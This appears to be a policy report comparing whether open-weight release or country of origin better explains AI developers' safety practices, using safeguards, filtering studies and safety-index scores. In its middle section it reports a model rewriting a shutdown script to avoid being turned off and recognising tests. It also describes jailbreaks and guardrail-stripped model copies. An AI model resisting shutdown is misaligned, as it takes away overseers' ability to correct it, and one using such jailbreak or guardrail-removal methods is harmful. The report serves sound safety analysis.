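# Whether release strategy or nationality better explains AI developers' safety practice

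## What is being compared, and why is it hard to separate?

Companies release large AI models in two main ways. Some publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. Others keep the weights and offer the model through a hosted service, an app or programming interface (API) that runs the model on computers the company controls. In late 2026, most leading companies that keep their weights are American, and most that publish them are Chinese.

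The two groups also differ in what they do about safety, and the two obvious explanations are release strategy and nationality. Release strategy is a developer's choice of open weights, hosted access only, or a mixture of the two. Nationality here means the country where a developer has its headquarters, with the laws and norms it faces there. Comparing Anthropic in San Francisco with DeepSeek in Hangzhou can't show which explanation is better, because the two companies differ in both respects.

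### Weights, and the ways of releasing them

Muse Spark Open, a model that Meta published in October 2026, consists of 816 billion numbers. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them can hold the whole model. Producing the numbers for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying them costs almost nothing.

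Someone with a copy of a model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. A hospital might do this to get better medical notes, and an attacker might do it to remove the model's refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public. A closed model's weights stay with the developer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists seven finer grades of release, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat apps and APIs, to full publication of weights, data and code. A model whose weights cannot be downloaded counts as closed, even if an API lets customers fine-tune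 it on the company's own machines. The download matters most for safety because the developer cannot recall copies or make anyone install a fix.

Most of these models don't meet the stricter definition of "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition requires. Licences also vary. In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) contrasts DeepSeek's permissive licence with those of Muse Spark Open and of Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, which both require a separate agreement from larger businesses that sell access to the model. A licence may restrain a law-abiding company but does little to stop someone who means harm, so all of these models count as open-weight here.

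A developer can also use staged release, offering a model through a hosted service first and publishing its weights later, if at all. Mistral, a Paris company, put its Mistral Large 4 into public preview on 6 October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that the weights would follow after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Mistral had published them by 29 October. Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3 in July, on a shorter schedule. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, gives 17 July for the launch and 27 July as the deadline for the weights. Finally, some companies are mixed, publishing the weights of some models and withholding those of others.

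### What counts as safety practice

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Some safeguards are inside the model, as when the developer trains it to refuse certain requests or leaves dangerous material out of its training data. Hosted safeguards, such as a filter on incoming requests, run on the provider's computers, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get them. Moonshot and Mistral also run hosted services, so it would be unfair to compare the bare weights of Moonshot's Kimi with the Claude app and all its filters, then attribute the difference to the companies.

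A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with, for example, cyberattacks or biological weapons. For an open-weight model, the test has to cover what the model could do after someone has fine-tuned it for harm. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it published in August 2025, and reported that the versions it had fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. Some evaluators instead look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues object that each release can look acceptable next to the previous one while the total risk keeps rising.

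Safety frameworks are published policies in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Disclosure, meaning what a developer tells outsiders about its tests and their results, needs separate treatment because a company can have a framework without publishing assessments under it. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, which released the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025 with no public assessment under its own framework.

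### The two explanations

The argument for release strategy is that it affects what a developer can still do after launch. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, close accounts and change a filter the same day. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people run. If the available tools differ that much, safety practice should differ too, whatever the developer's country.

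This doesn't settle which group will be more careful. An open-weight developer might do less because many of the usual measures are no use to it, or it might do more before launch because that is its last chance to make the model safer. The second possibility fits Meta's statement that Muse Spark Open received additional safety training because its weights are open.

The case for nationality is harder to state because nationality combines several things: the law, the regulators who enforce it, what local engineers and executives expect of each other, and the customers and investors a company has to please. The legal part is the easiest to see. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues described a European code of practice that advised core safety measures for all general-purpose models, open or closed. The Chinese rules also covered both kinds but concentrated on matters like content control and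 user rights, and the United States had no enforceable framework for open-weight models. If these national factors drive safety practice, a Chinese and an American developer would behave differently even if both published every model they made.

Both arguments can appear in the same essay. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, says open weights are a special problem because users can strip out the guardrails and nobody can recall a copy. He also says the United States is better able than China to make open-weight models safer, since it leads in safety research and hosts an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. The point about recall is true of any downloaded file. The point about America is weaker evidence on this question, because talent and computing power show what American companies could do, which may differ from what they do.

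### Who releases what

The table sorts fourteen developers by country and by how they release their flagship, the most capable model they offer. A year in brackets is the year the entry describes.

| Developer | Country | Flagship | Flagship's weights | Mixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 Astra series | Closed | Yes: gpt-oss is open |
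| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | Gemini 4 | Closed | Yes: Gemma 4 is open |
| xAI | United States | Grok (2025) | Closed | Yes: some older Grok models are open |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder Full | Closed | Yes: Muse Spark Open and Muse Glimmer are open |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron | Open | |
| IBM | United States | Granite (2025) | Open | |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | Open, after a hosted preview | Yes: Mistral Medium 3 was closed (2025) |
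| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 series | Open | |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | Closed | Yes: many other Qwen models are open |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | Open | |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao (2025) | Closed | Yes: Seed-OSS is open |
| Baidu | China | Ernie (2025) | Open for some versions | Yes |

Meta's row covers both a closed flagship and what was, for about six weeks, the strongest American open-weight model. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes the company releasing both within days of each other. Until recently, many observers would have considered Alibaba a straightforward open-weight developer, but *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, November 2026) reported the launch of Qwen4-Max, whose weights Alibaba has not released. IBM publicly supports open models as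 well as publishing them. A Chinese commentary, *美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争* (孙, 2026), lists it with Nvidia and Microsoft among the founders, in July 2026, of an alliance for open and secure AI.

Excluding Mistral, which is neither American nor Chinese, eight of the thirteen remaining developers fit the usual pairing. Five are American with closed flagships, and three are Chinese with open flagships; Baidu half fits. This majority is smaller than one would expect from talk of "American closed models and Chinese open ones". The list is also somewhat unrepresentative, since Nvidia and IBM are on it because they publish weights.

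Release strategy and nationality look much more closely linked among the strongest models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports rankings from a popular leaderboard where users vote between answers. On 4 December 2025, 23 of its 25 top-scoring open-weight models were Chinese, and the other two came from Mistral and OpenAI. The top closed models came from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Usage followed a similar pattern in August 2026, when eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights. Mozilla counts seven of those eight as Chinese-built.

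American companies have since narrowed the gap. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was still Chinese, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it only about three months ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo.

### Why the overlap is a problem

When two possible causes occur together, so that the effect of each is hard to separate, statisticians call it confounding. A little algebra shows how it works here. Suppose someone scores developers on safety practice. Let $r$ be the number of points a developer gains from keeping its weights closed, and $n$ the number it gains from being American instead of Chinese. Then the gap between a typical American closed developer and a typical Chinese open one is

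$$\text{gap} = r + n$$

If the gap is 20 points, release strategy could account for all of it ($r = 20$, $n = 0$) or for none of it ($r = 0$, $n = 20$). It is even possible that $r = 30$ and $n = -10$, in which case being American makes practice worse and the comparison hides it. Adding more companies of the same two types doesn't help, because each gives the same sum again. Other combinations do help. An American open developer differs from a Chinese open one by $n$ alone, and from an American closed one by $r$ alone. (This assumes that the two effects simply add. If opening a model changes a Chinese company's behaviour more than an American company's, closed Chinese developers are needed as well.)

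The same problem arises among users of AI. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) examined 21 million scientific articles and found that open-weight models were becoming more common, but much of the apparent preference for openness followed geography. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model, and they specifically favoured Chinese models. In 2026, the adjusted share using Chinese open-weight models was 37.1% for papers from Chinese institutions and 9.2% for papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the shares were 15.0% and 18.5%. Dunivin could separate openness from geography with a regression because the data included 157,446 papers that used language models. With only fourteen developers, a regression would be nearly useless, so this report has to rely on well-chosen comparisons.

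The two explanations are also hard to separate because a developer's country can influence its release strategy. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that government support played a substantial role in China's open-weight boom, though it was not the only cause. American export controls may also have contributed by limiting the chips Chinese companies can get. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, and Krywko notes that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines.

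Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech called for both openness and "security and controllability", and argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. To the extent that domestic policy pushes a company to publish its weights, a safety practice that results from publishing is an indirect effect of nationality. Comparing only open-weight developers would miss that effect.

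### Three ways to separate them

The most direct approach is to look at developers that break the usual pairing of American companies with closed models and Chinese companies with open weights. The American exceptions include Nvidia and IBM, as well as Amazon, whose Ergo weights came out on 1 December 2026, and the startup Reflection, whose first model is Beam. The Chinese exceptions are ByteDance and now Alibaba, with its flagship. If release strategy drives safety practice, Nvidia should resemble DeepSeek more than Anthropic, and ByteDance should resemble the American closed developers. If nationality drives it, Nvidia should resemble Anthropic, and ByteDance should resemble DeepSeek. Mistral gives a partial test. If it closely resembles the Chinese open-weight developers despite very different laws, that would favour release strategy, but a difference could come from European rules or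 from something particular to Mistral.

But these companies are unusual in other ways. Nvidia makes its money from computing hardware and gains when more people run models, as 孙 observes, so it differs from a typical AI developer in more than publishing weights. Capability also differs. Raschka puts Ergo 177 days behind the best closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, and a weaker model may need fewer precautions.

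Comparing two models from one company that releases both open and closed models avoids much of this, because the headquarters, the law and most of the staff stay the same. If release strategy is the better explanation, Meta should treat Muse Spark Open differently from Muse Wonder, OpenAI should treat gpt-oss differently from its GPT models, and Google should treat Gemma differently from Gemini. If nationality is the better explanation, each company should treat its models roughly equally. Meta's extra safety training fits the first prediction, while its use of the company-wide safety framework to evaluate the open model fits the second. However, a shared framework might only show that companies prefer a single policy, whatever country they are in.

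Here too, the open model is usually the weaker one. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely a safety-tuned version of Muse Spark 1.2, which would make it older than Meta's best closed models. Staged release avoids this problem because it involves a single model. If release strategy explains safety practice, developers should do additional safety work between the preview and the release of the weights. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports three weeks of extra training that raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence, so at least part of that interval went into improving the model's capabilities.

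The last approach follows one company through a change in release strategy. Baidu's chief executive was among China's strongest advocates of closed models until the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. OpenAI published gpt-oss after six years without an open-weight language model. Meta built its reputation on the open Llama models, then kept its Muse models closed. It began publishing weights again in August 2026 with the small Muse Glimmer (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). If release strategy matters, a company's safety practice should change around the time of the switch. If nationality matters, safety practice should stay the same through the switch and change when the home country's law does, for open and closed developers alike.

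A company that opened its models in 2025 and wrote its first safety framework the same year may only have been following the industry, since many companies published or updated frameworks that year. Researchers can account for this by comparing the company over the same months with another in the same country that did not change its release strategy, and attributing to the switch only the difference between their changes in safety practice. For Baidu, one possible comparison through 2025 is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that was already publishing its weights before Baidu switched and continued afterwards.

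## Which safeguards survive when the weights are published?

Release strategy has its most direct effect on safeguards, because some of them work only on computers the developer controls. To see which ones, suppose someone asks a model for help growing a dangerous virus, first through a company's hosted service and then on a downloaded copy.

### The request in a hosted service

The user needs an account, so the company can ask for payment details or proof of identity, turn away people it has banned, and reserve riskier features for customers it has vetted. Before a request reaches the main model, an input filter checks it. The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. If the request passes, the main model may still refuse it, because the developer trained it to do so. If the model answers, an output filter can block the text before it reaches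 the user.

The company also keeps records, so it can notice an account that spreads a dangerous project over many innocent-looking questions. When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, the company can change the filter or the model for every user at once. The second update to the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) adds that providers can monitor the model's internal computations and the reasoning it writes out before answering.

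Every one of these layers can be bypassed. Bengio and colleagues put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half, given ten attempts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Layered safeguards still help because a harmful request has to get past all of them. If the input filter, the model's refusals and the output filter each missed one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a thousand would succeed, compared with one in ten with the refusals alone. In practice the mistakes are somewhat related, since a skilled attacker designs a request to beat every layer.

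### The request on a downloaded copy

Of these safeguards, only the refusal training comes along with the weights. How much protection remains then depends on who runs the copy.

| Safeguard in the hosted service | On a copy run by a careful business | On a copy run by someone who means harm |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Only those the business adds | None |
| Input filter | Only if the business installs one | None |
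| Refusal training | Present, though ordinary fine-tuning can weaken it | Present at first, but removable |
| Output filter | Only if the business installs one | None |
| Monitoring | The business's own records | None |
| Later patches | Only if the business installs the new version | None |

An attacker may not need to remove a model's refusals personally. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the guardrails deliberately removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hundreds of these derive from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Hugging Face can take such copies down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse. Takedowns do little to stop a determined person who has already saved a copy or finds one elsewhere.

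Developers can preserve a little of the monitoring by embedding a watermark, a hidden pattern, in the weights. The watermark may help investigators work out afterwards which model someone misused, but it doesn't alert the developer while the misuse is happening.

### What release strategy decides

Release strategy limits hosted safeguards in the same way in every country. A developer in Hangzhou and one in California that publish the same kind of model lose the same controls over other people's copies. Even if a government ordered both to filter every request, they could do so only for requests that reach their own servers. In the earlier equation, if the score measured only control over downloaded copies, $r$ would equal the whole gap and $n$ would be zero.

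This claim is about what developers can do, not how hard they try. A closed developer can fail to use any of its tools, and it has them only as long as the weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues point out that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of published weights, possibly without any of the precautions a developer takes before a planned release. They knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

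Nationality can still matter when other companies host the model. An American cloud company that offers Moonshot's Kimi can add its own filters, and American law could require it to. But the relevant nationality is then the host's rather than the developer's, and the filters don't affect anyone running a private copy.

### One set of weights, with and without guardrails

With DeepSeek's V4 Pro, researchers can measure the effect of added guardrails separately from everything else about the developer. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, to test the August 2026 version of the model for risks involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model's behaviour with and without added guardrails.

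In some of the tests, the model could interfere with a shutdown script, a short program meant to turn it off. It rewrote the script to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI also attacked the model with jailbreaks that adapted to its responses. These lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest improvement for biological risks.

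Both systems in this comparison have the same developer, country and weights, so nationality can't explain the difference between them. The comparison is fairly strong evidence that someone who downloads V4 Pro and adds no safeguards gets a considerably less safe system than the guarded service, but it isn't evidence that publishing weights made DeepSeek careless.

The shutdown figures need some caution because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests, which could have pushed either rate up or down. The 28-point difference is probably more reliable than the two rates, but this assumes the guardrails didn't change how often the model noticed the test. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese AI-safety group had also found a DeepSeek model able to disable shutdown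 software, so the behaviour doesn't look like a fluke of one assessment.

Concordia AI tested the model through an API and did not fine-tune it. The unguarded results therefore show only how the model behaves without filters, and someone who altered the weights could presumably get more harmful output. DeepSeek paid for the work, which is reason for some suspicion, but it agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings.

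Neither release strategy nor nationality explains one further result. Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the August version was much safer than the one DeepSeek had released in April, although DeepSeek was still a Chinese company and still published its weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

An open-weight developer can try to build more protection into the weights. The most promising method so far is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

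O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, identical except for their data and any defences added later. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. One model trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged every document containing at least two terms connected with risky biology. In some versions, flagged documents then went to a classifier, which classified them as either risky or ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded all the flagged documents, about 8.4% of those in the main stage of training. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

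The team then asked the models questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

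The more important result for open weights is that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on text from the removed field, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning the material for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the main defences added after training. So filtering should also protect a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its medical notes from accidentally making the model dangerous.

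Filtering has serious limits, several of which the team demonstrated themselves:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for example through a search tool. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped with this. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.
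- Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as writing offensive text. It probably would not have stopped V4 Pro from rewriting a shutdown script.
- The models were small and not competitive even for their size. Muse Spark Open has more than a hundred times as many parameters.
- The experiment covered only biology. Material on cyberattacks overlaps with ordinary programming, which customers want, so removing it may cost more. (Moonshot removed some from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro anyway.)

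Researchers also disagree about how much protection resistance to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning provides. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't a large amount, but they expect suitable text to be hard to get, since the harmless stand-in they used came from a project that cost over $200,000. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to undo the filtering would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already has the text. The estimates are compatible, since one is about data and the other about computing. Together they imply that filtering mainly stops people who lack the data or the skill, and would do much less against a well-prepared group.

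Maiwald and colleagues found the same weakness in models trained on protein sequences instead of language. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities mostly intact, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the performance for about $80 of computing, even on the largest model. That cost also rose with model size, which is mildly encouraging.

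Newer methods try to improve on discarding whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data, using medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though they knew less about medicine.

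Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and used some of the removed medical documents as negative examples. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to become worse at predicting those documents. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model on medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of what the model had trained on. (It isn't comparable with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which comes from a different test on a larger model.)

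Closed developers can use these methods too, and several say they filter their data. Publishing the weights makes a developer rely more on filtering. For OpenAI's main models, filtering is one safeguard among many, but for a downloaded copy it may be the only one that an attacker can't remove in a few hours.

### Other substitutes

A developer can also train the finished model to resist tampering, for instance by simulating attacks during training and rewarding the model for continuing to refuse. This has worked less well than data filtering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences, and found at least one highly effective attack on every model. This is probably because such training hides a capability without removing it, so an attacker can recover it.

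Developers can also publish a filter along with the model. In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight classifier with 3 billion parameters. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that the user writes a rule in plain language, such as a ban on promoting violence against a protected group, and Shieldstral scores whether a text or image breaks it. The user can change the rule without retraining the classifier, which fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Alibaba has published classifiers for the same purpose under the name Qwen3Guard, so developers in both Europe and China have taken this approach.

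According to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, Mistral offers no hosted version of the filter, so anyone who wants it has to run it themselves. That suits a school or a bank that wants to protect its own users and would otherwise have to build something. It doesn't stop the person asking about the virus. People who mean harm won't install a filter against themselves, so published classifiers can replace hosted filters only for cooperative users.

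Finally, the developer can delay releasing the weights, as OpenAI did in July 2025 when it postponed gpt-oss for more safety testing. During a hosted preview like the one for Mistral's Large 4, all the hosted safeguards work, and the company can still fix what testers find. That protection ends when the weights are published, so the benefit of a delay depends on the work done during it.

DeepSeek has now formalized this decision. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a policy of 3 December requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. Before publishing, DeepSeek is to test the model without its server-side filters. If the model matches the leading closed ones in any of four areas of risk, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if its analysis shows a margin of safety. The policy is too new for anyone to know how strictly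 DeepSeek will apply it. If DeepSeek does hold some weights back, it will become a mixed developer for safety reasons, and its safety practice will have shaped its release strategy rather than the reverse.

### When the open-weight developer is also the host

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral publish weights but also run hosted services, where they can use every safeguard that Anthropic or OpenAI can. If Z.ai's own API returned an answer to the question about the virus and Anthropic's blocked it, the fact that Z.ai publishes its weights wouldn't excuse the difference.

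Publication could still weaken a company's incentive to pay for a strict filter. Other companies host popular open-weight models, so a user it blocks can easily get the same model elsewhere. But a filter on the official service would still stop most casual users, who won't buy the hardware that a model like Muse Spark Open needs just to ask a dangerous question again.

Nationality could also matter here. Filters use computing power, which export controls have made scarcer for Chinese companies, and each country's rules affect what a public service has to block. So if open-weight developers guard their hosted services less well than closed developers do, the cause could be a weaker incentive, a shortage of chips, different rules or neglect.

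With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the Concordia assessment, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Both come from Chinese companies that publish their weights, so the assessment doesn't settle whether release strategy or nationality better explains safety practice. A better test would compare the official services of a Chinese open-weight developer, a Chinese closed one and an American open-weight one on the same harmful requests.

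## What do scorecards and disclosure counts show when companies are sorted both ways?

The evidence so far comes from individual safeguards and models. Outside organisations have also scored whole companies on how they handle risk and how much they disclose. Sorting those scores by country and then by release strategy shows which better separates high scorers from low ones. The result depends a lot on how one classifies Meta and Alibaba, and on which companies the scorers included.

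### How the AI Safety Index works

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Each indicator covers one specific practice, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models or lets independent experts test a model before launch. The indicators belong to six domains:

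- risk assessment (6 indicators), mainly dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing
- current harms (9), which combines benchmark results with privacy, watermarking, military use and the company's record of incidents
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety (4), meaning preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability (4), mostly company structure and protection for whistleblowers
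- information sharing (10), which includes voluntary commitments and positions on regulation

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, most of them university researchers, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. They could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

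The table gives the overall scores and two of the domain grades. The weights column describes the flagship model the reviewers looked at, which was closed for both Meta (Muse Spark) and Alibaba (Qwen 3.5 Max).

| Company | Country | Flagship's weights | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Closed | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | Closed | 2.28 | C+ | C |
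| Google DeepMind | United States | Closed | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | Closed | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | Open | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba | China | Closed | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | United States | Closed | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | Open | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | Open | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute chose companies mainly for the strength of their models and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. As a result, the index leaves out Nvidia and IBM, the American companies that would be most useful for separating the effect of release strategy from that of nationality.

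### Sorting the nine companies

The five American companies average 1.78 and the other four average 0.64, a gap of about 1.15 points. The American company scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairings between the two groups. In the other two, xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba.

The three Chinese companies average 0.74, less than half the American average. The Future of Life Institute describes inadequate safety as a global problem rather than a regional one, because the United States, China and Europe each have one company with a failing grade. That is true of the failures, but it is a poor summary of all the scores.

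Sorting by release strategy is harder. Suppose we count Meta as closed, because its flagship model was closed, and Alibaba as open, because it has published so many other Qwen models. The closed group is then exactly the five American companies, and the two averages are again 1.78 and 0.64. In the earlier equation, $r + n$ is about 1.15, and the index gives no way to divide that sum between $r$ and $n$.

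Now suppose one counts Meta as open, on the strength of its years of publishing Llama models. This gives an American open developer to compare with the rest. The four remaining closed American companies average 1.90, Meta has 1.32, and the non-American companies still average 0.64. So

$$r = 1.90 - 1.32 = 0.58, \qquad n = 1.32 - 0.64 = 0.68$$

and the two explanations share the gap almost equally.

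This estimate is very fragile. Leaving out xAI alone, which fits the usual pairing, raises the closed American average to 2.32 and $r$ to 1.00, nearly doubling the apparent effect of release strategy. Meta's classification is also doubtful, since all of its Muse models were still closed when the institute collected its evidence.

A more basic problem is that neither classification applies the same rule to Meta and Alibaba. Their positions were similar in June 2026, when each kept its flagship model closed and had published the weights of other models. They should therefore have the same label regardless of country, and treating both as mixed developers allows two fairly direct comparisons.

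Meta and Alibaba have roughly the same release pattern but are from different countries, and Meta scores 0.45 higher. Alibaba and Z.ai are from the same country, but Alibaba's flagship is closed while Z.ai's has open weights. Alibaba scores 0.01 lower, which is effectively a tie, since one reviewer changing one domain grade by a full letter would move a company's overall score by at least 0.02. The two also received the same letter in five of the six domains, differing only in governance, where Alibaba got a D- and Z.ai an F.

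Together these comparisons favour nationality, but not decisively. Alibaba scored 0.40 above DeepSeek, which, like Z.ai, publishes its flagship's weights. Comparing Alibaba with DeepSeek alone would therefore suggest that release strategy matters about as much as nationality. Comparing Alibaba with the average of DeepSeek and Z.ai reduces the advantage of a closed flagship to 0.20, less than half of Meta's lead over Alibaba.

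Responding to the survey may also affect a company's score. The top five companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, all answered it, and the bottom four did not. The gap between the two groups is 1.25 points, slightly larger than the gap between American and non-American companies. Answering probably explains part of the gap directly, since the survey let companies describe practices they hadn't published and answering it is itself one of the 37 indicators. Companies with more safety staff also likely have more to report and more people to fill in forms. Z.ai answered and Alibaba did not, so Alibaba's actual practice might be slightly better than Z.ai's even though their scores are tied.

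### The American lead varies by domain

The overall score averages together very different things, and the split by country is much sharper in some domains than in others.

In risk assessment, every American company got a better grade than every non-American one. The contrast is even clearer in the evidence the reviewers used, which the Future of Life Institute publishes. All five American companies had published evaluations of biological or chemical risk and of cyberattack risk for the model being assessed. The reviewers' sheets record no such evaluations for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai had reported GLM-5's score on a public test of finding software vulnerabilities, but as a measure of ability rather than as part of a risk assessment.

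Alibaba's flagship model was closed, yet the company got the same F as the companies that release their weights. If being closed led developers to publish these evaluations, Alibaba should have published some too. It would be wrong to attribute its grade to Chinese law or norms in particular, because Mistral, a French company, also got an F.

 What the split shows is a difference between the American companies and everyone else.

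Grades for safety frameworks divide the same way, though xAI's D is only one step above the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba received. In existential safety, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a D or D+, and the other six companies all failed, including Meta and xAI, so grades don't differ by country below the top three.

The order changes most in current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C-, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F, and DeepSeek tied with Meta. Converting the letters back into numbers gives an American lead of about 1.8 points in risk assessment and only 0.5 in current harms. (These are rough figures, because a letter covers a range of scores.)

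This domain is the closest to what the models do, but its grades don't quite show that Chinese companies build models about as safe as American ones and merely write less about them. The institute had no results for Muse Spark on any of its four sets of safety benchmarks, so Meta's D- can't reflect poor performance on them. Reviewers pointed to Meta's record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. Companies with enormous consumer products in the United States have more opportunities to cause harm there, and more journalists and lawyers investigate them.

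Chinese law also helped the Chinese companies in this domain. A 2025 national standard requires labels on AI-generated content, and the institute credited Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai with watermarking on that basis. It found no text watermarking at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. This is a clear effect of nationality, in the opposite direction from the overall scores. The standard applies to both open and closed developers, at least on their own services.

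### Does the index penalise open weights?

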